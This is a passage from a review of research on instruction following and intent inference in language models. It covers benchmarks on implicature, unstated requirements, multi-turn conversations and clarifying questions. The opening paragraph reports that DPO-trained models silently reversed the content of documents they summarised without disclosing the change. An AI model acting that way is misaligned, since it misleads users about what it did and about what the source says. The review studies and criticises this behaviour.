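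On documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar subjects, 91% of the 70B model's summaries were faithful after SFT, but only 36% were after DPO. In 47% of cases, the DPO model reported the opposite of what the document said without mentioning the change. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalised faithful summaries of harmful claims and that the models generalised from this. Safety examples can't be the only cause, because DPO still widened the gap by 11.5 points in a training run without them. Developers understandably don't want a model to repeat dangerous advice, but a reader who asks for a summary and gets a silently reversed one has no way of knowing that the model didn't follow the instruction.

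Tuning can raise or lower a model's sensitivity to wording, depending on which part of the prompt changes, and the results for paraphrases are mixed. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compares base and tuned models on multiple-choice questions whose options are labelled in different ways, such as with letters, numbers or Roman numerals. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten cases, but narrowed the spread in accuracy between label formats in only five. On the POSIX index, most tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions when only the template changed, but this evidently doesn't always extend to option labels. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report that tuned models did worse than their base versions on school mathematics, by up to 33 points, when asked to reason step by step without examples.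 The tuned models matched or beat the base models only when the prompt included worked examples.

No experiment here measures sensitivity to both an instruction's meaning and its wording in the same model before and after each stage of alignment training. Tülu 3 would suit such an experiment because its SFT and DPO versions are available, as is its base model, Llama 3.1. Running Farajidizaji and Raina's instructions on all three versions, with several paraphrases of each, would show whether a stage makes the model better at following instructions or only more sensitive to their wording.

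## How well do models work out what a user wants but has not said?

A model can follow an instruction exactly and still not give the user what they wanted. Suppose someone pastes a job application letter into a chatbot and writes, "Can you make this shorter?" Most people would take this as a request rather than a question about what the chatbot can do, but it leaves much unspecified.

| Left open | Possible readings | Words that would settle it |
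|---|---|---|
| Length | Trim a few sentences, halve the letter, or fit it on one page | "Cut it to 200 words." |
| Content | Keep every point in fewer words, or keep only the strongest points | "Keep the paragraph about my nursing experience." |
| Style | Only delete, or rewrite freely | "Don't change my wording." |
| Reply | The letter alone, or the letter with a list of the cuts | "Send only the letter." |

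Each sentence in the last column states an intention, so the model no longer has to infer it. A cue such as "Think about what I need before you answer" adds no information about the letter, but it might lead the model to notice that the job advert pasted above the letter sets a limit of 200 words. If the model gets the length right only after the cue, the prompt has helped it infer an intention, whereas a model that gets it right after "Cut it to 200 words" has followed an instruction. Ren and colleagues' explicit prompt stated a task, so it was not a cue.

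Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate inferring an intention from carrying it out. For a conversation *C*, a response *R* and the possible intentions *I*, they write

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_{I}P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

Here P(R | I) is the probability that the model gives response R once it has inferred intention I, and P(I | C) is the probability that it infers I from conversation C. Suppose a model infers the right intention behind the letter request 60% of the time and, when it does, responds well 90% of the time. If it never responds well after inferring the wrong intention, it succeeds 54% of the time. A cue that helps it infer the right intention 75% of the time raises its success rate to 67.5%, and stating the intention raises it to 90%. Researchers can therefore estimate how much having to infer the intention lowers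 a model's score by comparing its results on complete and incomplete versions of the same request.

Models often do much worse when users leave out part of what they want. On short tests of implied meaning, good models sometimes match people, although a gap remains on harder questions. On longer tasks, success can fall by more than half when the request omits requirements, and telling the model to look for them recovers only part of the loss.

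### What a speaker implies

If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other person replies "I wore gloves", the answer is no. Linguists call this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 short exchanges like this one. For most models, they added "which means yes" or "which means no" to the end of the exchange and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

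The table shows the accuracy of some of the models with no worked examples in the prompt, with one and with five.

| Training | Model | None | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3 175B | 57.7% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Base model | Cohere 52B | 58.5% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| Tuned on dialogue | BlenderBot 2.7B | 53.4% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Tuned with one instruction per dataset | Flan-T5 11B | 60.8% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
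| Tuned with an instruction for each example | Cohere-command 52B | 60.2% | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| Tuned with an instruction for each example | text-davinci-001 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Tuned with an instruction for each example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.0% |

Training on dialogue didn't help, and neither did training on datasets that each had a single fixed instruction. Models did clearly better when every training example came with its own instruction. The cleanest comparison is between the Cohere base model and Cohere-command, which is the same model after this kind of training. Their scores differ by less than two points without a worked example and by almost ten with one. Cohere-command did just as well when Ruis and colleagues gave the examples random labels, so the examples had mainly shown it what form the answer should take. Tuning seems to have made the model better at interpreting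 replies, but the improvement became visible only once the model knew the format.

The OpenAI results are harder to attribute because the company had not published its exact methods, and some of these models, including GPT-4, had also been through preference training. With five examples that included written reasoning, GPT-4 reached 86.5%, the same as people. It then usually interpreted this exchange correctly: "Is there a bus I can get to the station?", "You can't rely on it." The reply means that there is a bus, but models had persistently taken it as a no.

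Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tried a more general cue. They gave models 520 questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite lies and remarks that break the usual rules of conversation. One ordinary prompt asked only for an answer, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning. Other prompts first summarised a theory of how people interpret each other. One was the philosopher Paul Grice's theory that listeners assume a speaker is cooperative, which means saying enough, telling the truth, keeping to the point and being clear. When a remark seems to break one of these rules, the listener looks for a meaning that would make it cooperative. The summary doesn't contain the answer to any of the questions, so it counts as a cue.

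Explaining the theory in the prompt raised accuracy in every model, from 3.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 9.6 points for Microsoft's Phi-4, and put GPT-4o above the human score. Naming the theory without explaining it added one to three points in larger models. With 520 questions, the margin of error on a single score is about three points either way, so a gain that small in any one model could be chance.

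The summary may have worked partly by revealing what was being tested. Its description of implied meaning hints that the literal answer may be wrong, while "think step by step" gives no such hint. The gain was largest for irony, where the literal answer is the opposite of the right one. Comparing the summary with a prompt that only warned "The speaker may not mean this literally" would show how much the theory itself contributes. Sato and colleagues also cite work by Wu and colleagues in which preference training with DPO improved inference of implied meaning more than supervised fine-tuning did.

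*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests whether models can interpret the same question correctly in different situations. "Don't you feel cold?" might be a rebuke or an offer, but when a timid guest says it to a host sitting beside an open window, it is a request to close the window. The model chooses from five interpretations. Most of the wrong ones would be right in some other situation, so avoiding the literal answer is not enough. On 400 hard items, OpenAI's o3 scored 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65%, GPT-5 62% and GPT-5-nano 45%, while people averaged 88%. Asking the models to explain their choice first mostly changed these scores by two points or less.

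The way Arai and Ren selected items exaggerates the gap between human and model scores. They kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, which makes a high human score almost certain. They then chose the hard items partly because models had disagreed with the annotators. On the full set, GPT-4o scored about 82%.

Many of the models' mistakes came from reading too much into the situation. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but one model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." When the prompt set out the steps a cooperative listener would take or warned against reading in hostility, GPT-5-nano's score on the full set rose from 41% to as much as 73%, and GPT-5-mini's from 71% to 81%. The larger models gained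 little or nothing. Arai and Ren wrote these prompts after studying the models' errors, so the prompts were tailored to the test. The pattern is still plausible, since a strong model may already do what the prompts describe without being told.

### What models fill in by default

In everyday use, models aren't given five interpretations to choose from. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) listed 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining computer code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. A travel adviser, for example, might need to mention visas or warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task and left out the other ten.

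Accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower on average when the prompt left it out. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations.

This suggests that much of the models' success comes from default behavior. A model that always opens with a summary will satisfy a user who wants one without inferring anything about that user. Conditional requirements are a better test, because a model has to recognize that a trip falls in the rainy season before it can warn about rain. Yang and colleagues also kept any requirement that at least one of three annotators thought important, so they measured how well models meet a typical developer's likely wishes rather than those of a particular user.

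In terms of the formula, stating every requirement in the prompt makes the intention certain but can make the model worse at carrying it out. Models met single requirements 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated only one. When it stated 19 together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. A few of the requirements conflicted, but conflicts don't explain many of the drops. These are older models, and newer ones may handle longer lists.

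### When the request arrives in pieces

People often say what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to build up a supply of 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and a simulated user supplies the other facts one at a time. A model that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will get three hours instead of the correct five, because it hasn't accounted for the eight snowballs that melt every hour.

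Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When all the pieces came as a list in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Splitting the instruction across messages made the models' best attempts only 16% worse, but more than doubled the gap between their best and worst attempts. The models tended to guess missing details, answer in full too early and then build on that answer after new facts had made it wrong. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others.

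Users rarely explain a task one fact per message, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also became unreliable when the instruction was split into only two parts. The simulated user always supplied all the information eventually, which real users may not do.

Newer models still have the problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same test, scored from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least, by 0.137, and Qwen3-14B's fell the most, by 0.224. The score of GPT-4o, which is much older than Luna, fell by 0.193.

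Li and colleagues then replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged." and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 51% of the failures into successes but also 15% of the successes into failures. The average score over all tasks rose by only 0.027. It rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software tools and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because an early draft of a program is often worth keeping. A model's own wrong guesses cause some of the failures, but deleting all of its earlier replies is a poor remedy.

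Liu and colleagues argue instead that guessing early is a sensible response to training that rewards helpful answers and discourages evasive ones, and that the guess will suit an average user rather than the actual one. This fits how InstructGPT's responses were judged, since the contractors didn't know the user's situation. Liu and colleagues also claim that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the conversation doesn't contain the missing information.

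That can be true halfway through a conversation, but in Laban's test the conversation contains all the information by the last message, and models do well when they get the same information all at once. Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, although the smallest model became worse at ordinary single requests. Liu and colleagues describe a loss of "approximately 60%" that is constant across models, but in Laban's data models kept roughly 60% of their score and lost about 40%.

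Their practical proposal is better supported than the theory. They put a second model between the user and the assistant, which uses lessons from earlier conversations that went wrong to rewrite the current one as a single explicit instruction. They report that this substantially reduced the loss. The second model infers the intention, so the assistant no longer has to.

Outdated requests in a conversation can still hurt a model's performance when it is told exactly what the user wants. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested conversations in which the user withdraws or replaces part of a request. As the amount of outdated information grew, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384. Giving the models the correct final version of the request helped, but they still did worse than when they received that request alone. This contradicts the assumption, in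 the formula at the start of this section, that a model that knows the intention will do equally well whatever else the conversation contains.

### Asking the user

A model that can't infer a wish can ask about it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 programming tasks from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client who knows the full requirements. It then has to write the software without further help, and the software must pass every test. The team tried two models under three conditions:

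| Model | No questions allowed | After asking questions | Full requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the main test, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

The first column understates how well the models infer what a client wants. The tests have to run the finished program, so the agent needs to know how the client wants to start it and what form the input and output should take. These choices are arbitrary, so the agent could not infer them even if it fully understood the client's goals.

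Li and colleagues also questioned the models about the requirements after the conversation with the client. Of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, models got between 2.8% and 6.4% plainly wrong. Each task has about five requirements, so if 5% of them went wrong independently and every such mistake led to faulty software, nearly a quarter of the tasks would fail for that reason alone. In 6% to 8% of all cases, the model explained the requirement correctly but then wrote code that failed the test for it.

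The simulated client was more reliable than most real ones, since another model checked every reply before the agent saw it. The agents also had explicit instructions to ask about anything critical. The results therefore show how much good questions help, but not how often a model would ask them without such instructions.

There is much less evidence on that choice. The early answers in Laban's conversations suggest that models often guess when nobody tells them to ask, and Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models had trouble noticing that a request was ambiguous. A useful measure would also have to penalise pointless questions. *ClarEval* (2026) scores coding agents on how many missing requirements their questions uncover and penalises redundant ones, on the view that one precise question is worth more than ten vague ones.

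### Finding out what the user doesn't know

Sometimes the user couldn't answer even a good question. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

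The team wrote 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in programming and 24 in research, with five requirements each. The initial request covers at most two of them. An agent can discover the others by reading the project's files and records or by running experiments. In the first of three conditions, the prompt tells the agent to treat the request as complete and infer nothing more. In the second, it tells the agent to treat the request as evidence of what the user needs. In the third, the agent gets the same instruction as in the second and the full list of requirements. The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements on the first attempt.

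| Model | Told to read literally | Told to treat the request as evidence | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 81.3% |

All eight stronger models lost between 53 and 67 points when they had to discover the requirements. Those scores count only complete successes, which makes the loss look larger, because a model fails if it misses one requirement out of five. But even when each requirement is counted separately, GPT-5.6 Sol met only 49% of them from the incomplete request, compared with 89% from the full list.

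The advice to treat the request as evidence is a cue, since it doesn't name any missing requirement. Compared with the literal prompt, it raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 percentage points, which shows that models respond to what the two prompts mean. But the literal prompt forbids inference and an ordinary prompt doesn't, so the cue would probably add less to an ordinary request.

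The models also met more requirements than the literal prompt stated. The initial request covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%, or about 14% of all requirements. The eight models met between 26% and 50% of all requirements under the literal prompt. They may have met some of the unstated ones by following ordinary good practice, as with the habits that Yang and colleagues found.

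Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and found that the agent had mishandled evidence about what the task required in 72 of them. In 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, its own test run printed the problem, but the agent never fixed it. When a simulated user reported problems, the stronger models fixed between 37% and 59% of them by the next attempt, often repairing the case the user mentioned without finding the rule behind it. They fixed at most 18% of the remaining problems before the user reported them. Having the agent write a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested.

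Incomplete requests are common, at least in programming. In 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, the team found that 56% of the initial requests left out something that later proved necessary. By inspecting the project, the agent could have worked out about half of the useful requirements that users added later. For many of the rest, it would presumably have had to ask.

### What developers aim for, and whether models have become too literal

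OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists among its aims working to "understand the user's goals, clarify assumptions and uncertain details". *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world, and that models should respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions from those with more authority. These documents describe OpenAI's goals but give no evidence of how often its models meet them.

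The aims can also conflict. The shop owner doesn't want to charge customers twice, so a good agent should prevent that without being told. But if it also finds customers who have already paid twice, the owner might want it to refund them, or might be alarmed that it moved money without permission. Filling in an unstated requirement is safest when the agent can easily undo the result. Otherwise, the agent should usually ask first, even if that causes a delay.

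Some people worry that models trained to follow instructions more exactly will do less to fill in what users leave unsaid. The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Performance on a requirement usually stayed about the same or improved after an update, but it fell in 23% of cases. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

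Yang and colleagues suggest that model updates improve instruction following while changing what a model does by default. That would explain why models meet unstated wishes less reliably, but it doesn't imply that they get steadily worse at it. The reasoning model o3-mini reliably met more unstated requirements than Llama 3.3 70B did, so a stronger model can be better at both following instructions and meeting unstated requirements.

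The shop-style tasks weakly suggest a trade-off. The three GPT-5.6 models met the fewest requirements when told to treat the request as evidence, and were among the four lowest of the eight stronger models when told to read it literally. We would expect this if they tended to read requests more literally. However, they also had the three lowest scores when given the full requirements, though by a smaller margin, so they may have been slightly worse at these tasks. Neither result isolates the effect of training a model to follow instructions more exactly, and the worry remains largely untested for the newest models.
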